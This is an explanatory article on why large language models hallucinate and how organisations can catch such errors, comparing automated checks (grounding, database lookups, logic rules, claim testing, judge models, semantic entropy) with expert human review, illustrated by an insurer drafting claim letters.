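# Catching AI Hallucinations with Expert Review and Technical Checks

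## What AI hallucinations are and where an organisation can catch them

A large language model is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and organisations use them to draft letters, summarise medical records, research the law and answer customers. These models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce plausible text that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposedly based on. The term is borrowed loosely from psychology, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that the fault differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience.

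Suppose an insurer's staff use a model to draft letters to policyholders. In a letter about a burst pipe, the model gives the policyholder's excess, the part of the loss she pays herself, as £250, but the figure in the claim file is £500. The draft contradicts a source the insurer supplied, so anyone who opens the file can see the error. The draft also mentions a law that gives her 30 days to appeal, but no such law exists. That statement is false about the world, and staff can't detect the error from the file.

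Researchers often call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, though usage varies. Kalai and colleagues count an output as intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt (the text the user gives the model). They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time.

A draft can also be true in every sentence but fail to mention that the policyholder may appeal. This is an omission, and it needs to be counted separately because software or a person checking each sentence against the file won't detect it.

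Inconsistency is a separate problem, in which a model gives different answers to the same question. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring such instability, uses the word confabulation for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. Three incompatible dates cannot all be right, so inconsistency is a warning sign that can be spotted without an outside source. Agreement between answers is much weaker evidence that they are right, because a model can be wrong every time, as it was in all ten counts of the letter D.

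### Why models produce them

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next word well. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely gets them wrong. But it can't infer a person's birthday from patterns. If the date is missing from the training text, the model will still produce one, even though any of 365 dates is about as plausible as any other.

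Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model which predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. For facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, one would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument relies on an old statistical method that uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

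The 2025 paper makes the argument more general by comparing writing with marking. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: treat a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). Kalai and colleagues prove that

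error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities, taken in bulk, depart from those of the training text. The intuition is fairly simple. An error that the sorter lets through has a high probability, so the model will sometimes generate it. A truth that the sorter rejects has too low a probability, and what is missing there has to sit somewhere else, which mostly means on errors, because there are so many more of them (364 wrong birthdays for each right one). With patternless facts the sorter does little better than a coin toss. The misclassification rate is then near one half and the floor on errors is near 100%.

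All this concerns the pretrained model, before developers train it further to behave well. Software that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the inequality because the software's δ would be very large. The 2023 title is therefore stronger than the result supports for a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

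Finished products still hallucinate, and the OpenAI researchers attribute much of this to how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher if only right answers count, but if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

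Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard in which four leading models answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained where their two answers disagreed. Each model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard. The researchers propose that test-setters state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If the penalty is three points, for example, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy creates a bad incentive, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in current products that incentive has caused.

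There are other causes too. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), traces hallucinations to the data, the training and the moment of use, when a vague prompt or randomness in word choice can cause errors. In one of its examples, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produced fluent but fabricated prescriptions from incomplete clinical prompts. The insurer's problem looks more like this example than the birthday one. The policyholder's excess is unlikely to be in any training text, so a reliable figure has to come from the claim file, and if the file doesn't include it, the model may well invent one.

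### Rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. On version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Argon's 4% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. It is not the share of all questions that Argon gets wrong. The choice of denominator makes a large difference for Fable 5.1, which at its maximum setting answers 68% of questions correctly and has a net score of 46. Artificial Analysis (2025) describes that kind of score as one point for each right answer, minus one for each wrong answer, and zero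 for abstaining. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, but its hallucination rate is roughly 69% because that rate counts only the 32% of questions it did not get right.

By the same arithmetic, Argon must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, because its net score is below Fable's 46, the third highest. Its low rate of 4% is largely due to not answering. That is better for some purposes, but an organisation that needs an answer will have to get it elsewhere.

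Rates differ even more between tasks. Vectara, a software company, runs a leaderboard that tests whether models' summaries are consistent with the articles they are given, which doesn't require recalling obscure facts. A model could decline every hard question about company law and still misreport an article it was given, or the reverse. Even scores from different editions of the same benchmark aren't comparable. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores dropped although the models had not changed. The insurer has to check a sample of its own letters to find out how many are wrong, because none of these figures measures that.

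### Where the insurer can stop a bad letter

The insurer's first chance to prevent errors comes when managers choose which letters a model will write. A partial refusal based on a policy clause contains many details that could be false, while an acknowledgement that a claim has arrived contains few. If the managers leave refusals to claims staff, the model won't give the wrong excess for the burst pipe.

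If the model does draft the letter, the next chance to deal with errors is during generation. Staff can give the model the claim file and policy wording and require it to base the draft on them, which engineers call grounding. They can also tell it to leave a blank wherever the file has no figure. Software then runs an automated check on the draft, for example by comparing its amounts with the claim record, and passes, flags or blocks it. A routing rule determines whether the letter goes out, stops or goes to a reviewer, the person who checks an output before use. The reviewer can consider questions that comparing amounts doesn't answer, such as whether the exclusion for gradual leaks applies to this pipe.

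Release is the last point at which the insurer can stop the letter before it affects anyone. After that, the policyholder is best placed to notice a mistake, but she doesn't have the claim file and has little reason to doubt a letter from her own insurer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, makes a similar distinction. Grounding and human review can improve the information before it reaches the user, while disclaimers, labels and source links leave it unchanged and are meant to influence what the user does with it. A general warning that errors are possible is the easiest of these for an organisation to add, but the review found its effects weak and mixed.

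Later still, an auditor can take a sample of sent letters, check them thoroughly against the files and write to the customers who received letters with errors.

"Human oversight" can refer to several kinds of work, including review, auditing and setting policy. A reviewer decides whether a single letter is right. An auditor uses a sample to estimate how many letters are wrong, which doesn't help customers whose letters fall outside it. Whoever sets policy decides what the model may draft, how strict the software should be and who can overrule it. An insurer that audits 500 of its 10,000 letters has human oversight, but its staff may not have read any of the other 9,500.

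### Counting what a check catches

Suppose the insurer drafts 10,000 letters a month with AI, and 200 of them (2%) contain a false statement that could change what a customer does or receives. The other 9,800 are sound. These numbers are invented. Suppose too that an automated check gives the following results.

| | Check flags | Check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters | 150 | 50 | 200 |
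| Sound letters | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All letters | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a check catches, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a check. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a check is useful, since one that passed every letter would be 98% accurate and catch nothing. Because sound letters are so common, even a 5% false-alarm rate means that the reviewer gets more than three sound letters for every faulty one.

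An escaped error is a faulty output that passes every check and goes into use. The 50 faulty letters that the software passed will escape if nobody else reads them. If the reviewer also misses 15 of the 150 faulty letters among the 640 flagged, a total of 65 faulty letters will reach customers. An audit of 500 sent letters would find about three of the 65, but could easily find one or six by chance.

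The table also shows more than the insurer would know in practice. Its managers can count the 640 flags on any ordinary day, but not the 50 misses, because nothing marks them. To estimate a detection rate, they have to plant errors in known places or pay someone to check a batch of passed letters from scratch.

### Doubting, verifying and relying

A reviewer's signature on the burst-pipe letter does not show what the reviewer did. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (checking it against at least one other source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A reviewer of AI drafts has to verify them against a source other than the AI that produced them, so asking the model whether £250 is correct does not count as verification.

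Any of these can happen without the others. The reviewer may feel uneasy about the £250 but approve the letter anyway because the queue is long. She may check the figure against last year's policy, find £250 there and approve the letter with more confidence than before, even though the figure is wrong. Or she may dislike the draft and write her own letter without ever learning which figure was wrong. She has then avoided relying on the draft, but nobody can correct whatever produced the mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, can also keep her from doubting the draft at all.

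Research has mostly measured reliance, the end of this process. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate bear on reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. As a result, when participants follow fewer wrong answers, experimenters often can't tell whether the participants checked more or trusted less. The difference matters to an insurer because a reviewer who trusts every draft less will also delay sound letters.

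The review suggests that source citations, which make answers easier to check, tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations on their own can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail also looks promising, though the evidence is limited.

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should do the checking. Some want software to do it, because software can test every letter the same way, at a volume no staff could read. Others want a qualified person to check every output before anyone acts on it, because judging whether a statement is true and whether it matters takes knowledge of the field and the case. Advocates of socio-technical design would plan the tools, tasks, staffing and authority to stop a letter as one system, because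 they think software and reviewers each do badly when one is simply added to the other.

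## The view that software should do the checking

The first argument for leaving the checking to software is volume. An insurer that drafts 10,000 letters a month sends about 500 every working day. SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), an article on a technology news site, says that systems across fields such as fraud detection and trading make millions of decisions per second. It calls the idea that people can supervise these one at a time "a comforting fiction". Holistic AI's *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-governing-AI*, from a company that sells software for governing AI, also argues that putting a human in the loop is no longer realistic.

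People also tire, and SAS (2025), an analytics software company, argues that reviewers miss problems in long texts and get bored with repetitive work. Its example is a user who sends 500 emails a day with a model's help. SAS asks how likely people are to catch the 10% of output that is wrong when the other 90% is right. The insurer's letters are right 98% of the time, so its reviewers would see errors even less often.

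A program applies the same check to the last letter on Friday as to the first on Monday. It is also easier to test than a person. Managers can run a new version of a check over old letters whose faults they already know, and see by the next morning what it would have caught. A reviewer rereading those letters under new instructions would remember them from the first time, which could skew the result.

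TCS, an IT services company, goes furthest and recommends controls on the model's output, "removing the need for manual review or correction". SAS, Holistic AI and TCS all have something to sell, so their pages are evidence of their views but not of how well the software works. But the argument holds even if the software is mediocre, because if nobody reads most of the insurer's letters, a mediocre check will still find errors that now go out in the post.

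### Grounding the draft in documents

To ground the burst-pipe letter, software uses the claim number to fetch the claim file and policy wording, picks out the passages about escaping water, and puts them in the prompt with an instruction to use nothing else. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an article on medical uses of these models, recommends the same approach with pre-approved sources. One advantage is that the system can refuse more safely when those sources contain no evidence.

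Retrieval takes time and money, so the system that Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* retrieves documents only when needed. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers without retrieval. Software splits the answer into separate claims, checks that they fit the terms of the question, and scores how reliable they seem. If the score reaches a threshold (70, for example), the user gets the answer. If not, the software identifies the subject of the question, searches trusted archives on it, discards irrelevant documents and has the model write a new answer from the rest. It then checks each claim in the new answer against the documents. If the support is too weak, it searches the open web, and if that also fails, the user gets an apology instead of an answer.

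The researchers tested this system on 650 questions from five benchmarks, and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared its answers with Llama's unaided answers. The system's win rate was 83.7% on questions about who held a post between two dates and 78% on questions about global statistics. Its groundedness scores, which measure how far the evidence supports an answer, ranged from 78.8% to 86.4%, so some of what it wrote lacked support.

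The system still tended to answer questions containing a false assumption as if the assumption were true. Suppose the insurer's first letter cites a nonexistent law that gives the policyholder 30 days to appeal, and she asks when her time runs out. A grounded model could find the date of the letter in the file, add 30 days and give her the result as her deadline.

Grounding also doesn't guarantee that the model reports its documents correctly. Haque and colleagues cite RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 hand-annotated responses, as evidence that models given retrieved documents still write unsupported statements. And grounding can't help if the document itself is wrong. If the claim file contains last year's policy schedule, with an excess of £250, the model will copy that figure, and it will pass every later check against the file.

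### Looking up figures and applying rules

Some statements in a letter can be checked against a single correct value in a database. A program can find every amount, date, policy number and legal reference in the draft, mostly by format, then compare each with the matching record and flag any difference. If the draft gives an excess of £250 and the claim record has £500, the program flags it. It also flags the invented law, because a search of a legislation database returns nothing. The same method exposes invented court cases and journal articles.

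A successful lookup shows only that the cited source exists. A letter that cites a real statute for a right the statute doesn't grant will still pass, because the title and year match. A correct figure can also be in the wrong place. If the record lists £500 as the excess, a crude comparison will pass the sentence "We will pay you £500."

Rules are harder to look up than figures, because the result depends on how several facts combine. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells automated reasoning checks that test a model's output with mathematical logic. Someone first has to turn the policy wording into formal rules, such as

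burst pipe AND home empty for more than 60 days → no cover

Software then translates the draft into statements of the same kind, and a logic program checks whether they are consistent with the rules. If the letter accepts that the house stood empty for 90 days but promises to pay, the program can prove that the letter contradicts the rules. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations*, insurance claims workers without technical training can use these checks to verify what a chatbot tells customers about their cover.

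AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) makes its main claim in the title. Byron Cook of AWS repeats the 99% figure in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026). That figure is the vendor's own maximum, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show the detection rate or the false-alarm rate.

The proof is the dependable part of this method. Errors can arise in writing the rules and in translating ordinary English into logic, and a sentence such as "the delay was due to the recent storms" may not correspond to any rule. In ITPro's report on the tool's 2024 announcement, *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, experts also expected the tool to miss some hallucinations.

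### Testing each claim against a source

Most sentences in a letter can't be checked against a database field or a formal rule, so software splits the draft into claims and tests each one against a text. "Your policy covers the burst pipe in your kitchen, less an excess of £250" makes three claims: the policy covers the damage, the pipe was in the kitchen, and the excess is £250. For each claim, the software finds the most relevant passage in the file and passes both to a model trained to judge whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. The model returns the probability that it does.

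Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, a benchmark of detection methods published in May 2026, combines these probabilities into one score for the whole answer:

hallucination score = 1 − (average probability of entailment across the claims)

Averaging the probabilities of a letter's claims can hide a false one. Suppose a letter makes ten factual claims, and the model gives the nine true ones a probability of 0.95 and the false one, about the policy excess, 0.05. The average is 0.86 and the hallucination score is only 0.14, the same as for a letter in which every claim gets 0.86. An insurer would do better to act on the lowest probability, since one wrong figure is enough to mislead the customer.

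If the source is not available, software can search for it. Cherif's method retrieves five passages for each claim, multiplies the probability that each passage entails the claim by the passage's relevance, and keeps the highest result. None of this requires a large model. Haque and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a small claim-checking model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

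Unlike looking up the title, claim testing can catch a draft that misdescribes a real source, provided the software finds the right passage. But it can't catch omissions, such as the missing right to appeal, because there is no claim to test.

One remedy is to reverse the test. The insurer lists what every refusal must contain, and the software checks whether the letter entails each item. This should work for anything the managers thought to list, but it won't work for a fact that matters only in this claim, such as a note in the file that an engineer has yet to inspect the pipe.

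### Asking another model

A judge model is a language model that assesses another model's output. The insurer's software sends it the draft, with or without the file, and a prompt containing a definition of a hallucination and instructions to judge whether the draft contains one. Judge models are attractive because they can check for many kinds of problems, including whether the letter answers the customer's question, and nobody has to write formal rules.

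Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested how well models detect hallucinations in real conversations between people and chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks used errors that researchers had told a model to make, which may differ from the ones it makes in ordinary use. Human annotators reviewed 800 answers from 400 English conversations held in 2023 and found hallucinations in 251 of the answers (31.4%). Six open models then judged each answer with only the question for reference.

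Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest detection rate, at 72%, but its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 28%. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B had a better balance, with a detection rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, more than twice the size of either, caught only 46%. When the judges also saw the previous exchange in the conversation, five of the six did slightly worse overall.

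People find this task hard too. On the 200 conversations that all three annotators marked, pairs of annotators agreed with an average F1 score of 74%, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. Qwen's F1 score against the final labels was 64%. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

A judge can also share the mistakes of the model it judges. If both models learned the same false rule about appeals from the same websites, the judge will approve the letter. Haque and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which one faulty model reinforces another's errors. The usual response is to choose a separately trained judge from another model family. Haque's team, for example, used Google's Gemma to assess answers from Meta's Llama. An insurer can also use several judges and take a majority vote.

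When Ren and colleagues had models vote, a panel of Gemma, Qwen 3 and a smaller Llama had an F1 score of 62.7% and a panel of five models had 58.9%, while Qwen 3 alone had 63.9%. The researchers suggest that the models tend to make the same errors. If two judges each miss 20% of the insurer's 200 faulty letters, both will miss only 4%, or eight letters, when their misses are unrelated, but 40 when they miss the same letters. Developers train on much of the same public text, so judges from different model families may still miss many of the same errors.

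The experiment is inconclusive, though, because the panels included weak judges that could outvote a stronger one, and none of the judges had a source to consult. A judge that has the claim file in its prompt depends less on what it learned in training, so it should be less likely to repeat the first model's errors of recall. It can still misread the file the same way the first model did, and nobody has measured how often that happens with insurance letters.

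### Abstention and semantic entropy

Software can also look for signs that the model has low confidence in an answer, and withhold the answer if confidence is too low. The simplest sign is the model's rating of its own answer. In one of Cherif's methods, the model rates each claim in its answer from 1 to 10, and the software averages the ratings. The insurer sets a threshold, and the software holds back any letter whose average falls below it. A higher threshold stops more faulty letters but also more sound ones.

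Another sign is the probability that the model assigns to each small piece of text as it writes. Probability spread over many possible next pieces indicates uncertainty about what to write. Some developers don't disclose these probabilities, so *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a cheaper substitute: running the finished answer through an open model and using that model's probabilities. But all such measures fail to distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may split probability between "Your excess is £500" and "You pay the first £500", although they mean the same thing.

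Semantic entropy is a way round this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Software then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other. Finally it measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

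H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers that have meaning k. (This is the simpler version, for models whose probabilities are not available. The full version weights the answers by their probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.)

Suppose the software asks ten times what the policyholder's excess is. Seven answers mean £250, two mean £500 and one means £350. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

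A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The maximum for ten answers is about 2.30 nats, when all ten differ in meaning. With a threshold of, say, 0.5, the software would hold the letter back. It could not identify £500 as the right figure, and a majority vote would have picked the wrong one. If all ten answers were £250, the entropy would be 0 and the letter would pass, although every answer was wrong.

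Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models, with ten answers to each question. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The software sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. All of these answers were right, but the software counted them as two different meanings and raised a false alarm.

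A whole letter takes more work to check, because two drafts may put different facts in a different order. To check short biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers used software to split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions three more times. This method worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

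The method takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), which proposes an estimate that needs less, points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers; ten answers make 45 pairs. Farquhar and colleagues avoid some of this work by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

### Errors that don't vary

Farquhar's team say plainly that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked at how much this matters. They put factual questions to two fairly small models, each in up to 30 different phrasings and with several settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the original error as unstable. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they classed it as persistent. (They call the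 persistent errors confabulations, which is unfortunate, since Farquhar's paper uses that word for the unstable ones and Yarin Gal is an author of both.)

At first, 36% of the errors were persistent. The researchers then added a version of the prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The model now expressed doubt in at least one version for most of the persistent errors, and only 4% of errors remained persistent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants software to abstain. But seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of the errors that remained, with large differences between detectors. They gave their highest scores to questions on which the model had expressed doubt in some version.

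Persistent errors were the hardest to catch but not the most numerous. Unstable errors made up 64% of the total, and the same detectors missed 36% of them, so they accounted for many more of the misses than persistent errors did. The proportions could be quite different in the insurer's letters, because the models in this experiment answered from memory, whereas an old schedule in the claim file will produce the same wrong excess however the software phrases the question.

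Persistent errors have two partial remedies. One is to use detectors that read a model's internal state instead of its words. These did better on persistent errors than on unstable ones, but they need access to the model's workings, which an insurer that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The other remedy is outside information. Methods that supplied it corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while other methods corrected almost none. Even 20% is low for methods meant to supply the missing fact, and Kim's team suspect that the methods often didn't retrieve the fact the model lacked.

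### How detection varied in HalluScan

HalluScan compares six of these methods on the same answers: claim testing with and without a search for evidence, a judge model, the model's rating of its own claims, semantic entropy, and a simpler measure of agreement between five answers. Cherif asked four very small models 50 questions from each of three areas, which gave 600 answers.

| Area | Answers with a hallucination | Mean AUROC of the six methods |
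|---|---|---|
| Science (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 93% | 0.600 |
| General knowledge (real Google searches) | 74% | 0.545 |
| Common sense (multiple-choice school science) | 2.5% | 0.660 |

The averages are not far above guessing. The best method over all 600 answers was the model's rating of its own claims, with an AUROC of 0.688. This counts against the view that a model can't usefully check its own work, although 0.688 is still too low to rely on. Agreement between answers came next, at 0.638, but 36% of the answers in the top eighth for agreement were wrong.

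Semantic entropy, the judge and the claim test with a search all tended to give higher hallucination scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Cherif explains that semantic entropy did this because these small models converged on the same misconception when they were wrong and varied more when they were right. He reversed the scores of all three methods before reporting the results, which he could do only because he already knew which answers were wrong. Even with its scores reversed, semantic entropy reached only 0.527, well below the 0.790 that Farquhar's team found with larger models.

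The high figure for common sense is weak evidence, because only five of the 200 answers in that area contained a hallucination, and all five came from one model. The whole benchmark is the work of one author. Its largest model has three billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model of 2026, so the benchmark can't show how well these methods would work on a good model's output. It does show that a method with a sound rationale can fail completely on a particular model, so an organisation needs to try a check on its own labelled examples before trusting it.

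Cherif also tested whether a threshold chosen in one area works in another. A threshold set on the science questions gave an average F1 score of 0.85 on those same questions but only 0.06 on common sense. Neither score means much, because a check that flagged every answer would score about 0.96 in science, where nearly every answer is wrong, and 0.05 in common sense, where nearly every answer is right.

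### What a flag is worth

The insurer's letters are much more like the common-sense questions, since 200 out of 10,000 are faulty. The automated check described earlier caught 75% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound letters. Suppose the managers make it stricter, so that it catches 80% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It now flags 160 faulty letters and 980 sound ones, so only 14% of its 1,140 flags are right, and it misses 40 faulty letters. It catches ten more faulty letters than before but wrongly flags 490 more sound ones.

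The same check would seem excellent if more of the letters were faulty. The table applies the 80% and 10% rates to 10,000 letters at three different shares of faulty letters: the insurer's, the share in the chatbot conversations and the share in HalluScan's science questions.

| Share of letters that are faulty | Flags that are right | Faulty letters that pass | Faulty share of the letters that pass |
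|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 40 | 0.5% |
| 31.4% | 79% | 628 | 9% |
| 93% | 99% | 1,860 | 75% |

Benchmarks in which many examples contain errors can therefore mislead a buyer. In the test by Ren and colleagues, 54% of Gemma's flags were right. If Gemma had the same detection and false-alarm rates on the insurer's letters, about 5% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, a tool that detects 80% of the errors in those letters would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%.

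People who favour software can reasonably reply that a flag doesn't have to go to a person. The software can have the model rewrite the letter and then test the new version, or it can send a standard letter instead. A customer who gets a plainer letter than necessary has lost little. The software can also take over some of the writing, for example by copying the excess straight from the claim record. The model then writes only the sentences around it and has no chance to invent £250.

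However, if the software keeps rewriting until a draft passes, it will eventually produce one with an error the check misses. Suppose an error recurs in every rewrite and the check catches it 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. The error then has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts. Limiting the number of rewrites and sending a standard letter once the limit is reached both help.

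The old schedule in the claim file is still a problem. Software can compare the file with another record and flag the conflict, but people have to decide which one is right and write the rules that the logic program applies. Cook, who argues for automated reasoning, accepts this. He told IT Brew (2026) that with these tools, "it's still humans making decisions about what should be true and not true".

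## The view that a qualified person should check every output

People who want a qualified person to check every output think many serious errors can be found only by someone who knows both the field and the case. For example, a claims handler may need only a minute to settle which excess applies to a burst pipe. Without a rule telling her to compare dates, she sees that the policy renewed in March with a higher excess, that the pipe burst in April, and that a colleague filed last year's schedule with the claim.

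*Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* reports interviews with physicians about DAXC, software that turns a consultation into a written note. One physician repeatedly found "did" in the note where the patient had said "did not". Another found mentions of people who were never in the room and events that never happened. Sentences with such errors read normally. Software that compares the note with the transcript will miss a mistake that is already in the transcript, but the physician can recognize it because she was at the consultation.

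An expert who has read the file can also notice what a draft leaves out, even if no manager thought to put it on the software's list. According to TechTarget, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that AI drafts of replies to patients reduce the workload only if a clinician reviews them before they go out, partly because clinicians have to add instructions for the patient. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," says Sarah Preum, who helped lead an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics, in C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* (2026).

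Some errors also matter more than others. If a letter puts the burst pipe in the bathroom instead of the kitchen, the mistake is probably harmless. But if it tells the policyholder she can throw away the damaged carpet before anyone has seen it, she could lose the claim. A program may well flag the wrong room and miss the bad advice about the carpet.

Finally, an expert can refuse to sign. Someone who signs a letter has a reason to read it properly, and in some professions a legal duty to. The junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, who saw AI-written ward notes in a simulation, expected to be personally responsible for reviewing, editing and approving every note. One of them said, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used."

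The argument for checking every letter, not just those the software flags, is that the software misses some faulty ones, 50 a month in the earlier example. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, gives this some support. In the real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it. But the edits don't necessarily mean the drafts contained errors. The drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies, so some edits may only have shortened them.

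### What a proper review involves

Before reading the draft of the burst-pipe letter, a careful reviewer opens the claim file and writes down her own answers on whether the policy covers the damage, what the insurer will pay, and what the policyholder has to be told. If she reads the draft first, she will search the file for its £250 figure and find apparent confirmation in last year's schedule.

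Next she marks the claims that could change what the policyholder does or receives: the excess, the decision on cover, the deadline and anything the letter promises. She checks each against a source other than the model, using this year's schedule for the excess and the text of the law for the deadline. If she can't find the law, she treats the deadline as false until someone finds it.

Some sentences need more checking than others. Bocconi University considers paraphrasing and translating generally low-risk because the model is transforming text the user already has, though the user should still check the result for misunderstandings. It considers retrieving facts and explaining concepts high-risk, and advises confirming those answers in authoritative sources. By that standard, a reviewer can read a polite opening paragraph quickly and spend her time checking a deadline.

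She then compares the draft with her own notes to see what is missing. This step is easy to skip because nothing in the draft prompts it. Finally, she approves the letter, corrects it or refuses to send it, and records what she checked so that an auditor can see she did more than glance at it and sign.

Most of the experiments on expert reviewers tested something a good deal looser than this.

### Trained physicians with faulty advice

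Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Using the advice was optional, and everyone could also consult conventional resources.

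Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

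These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the gap between them was probably larger in the cases with faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given faulty advice ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong, against 90.5% for their colleagues. They still reached the right diagnosis more often than not, despite the faulty advice.

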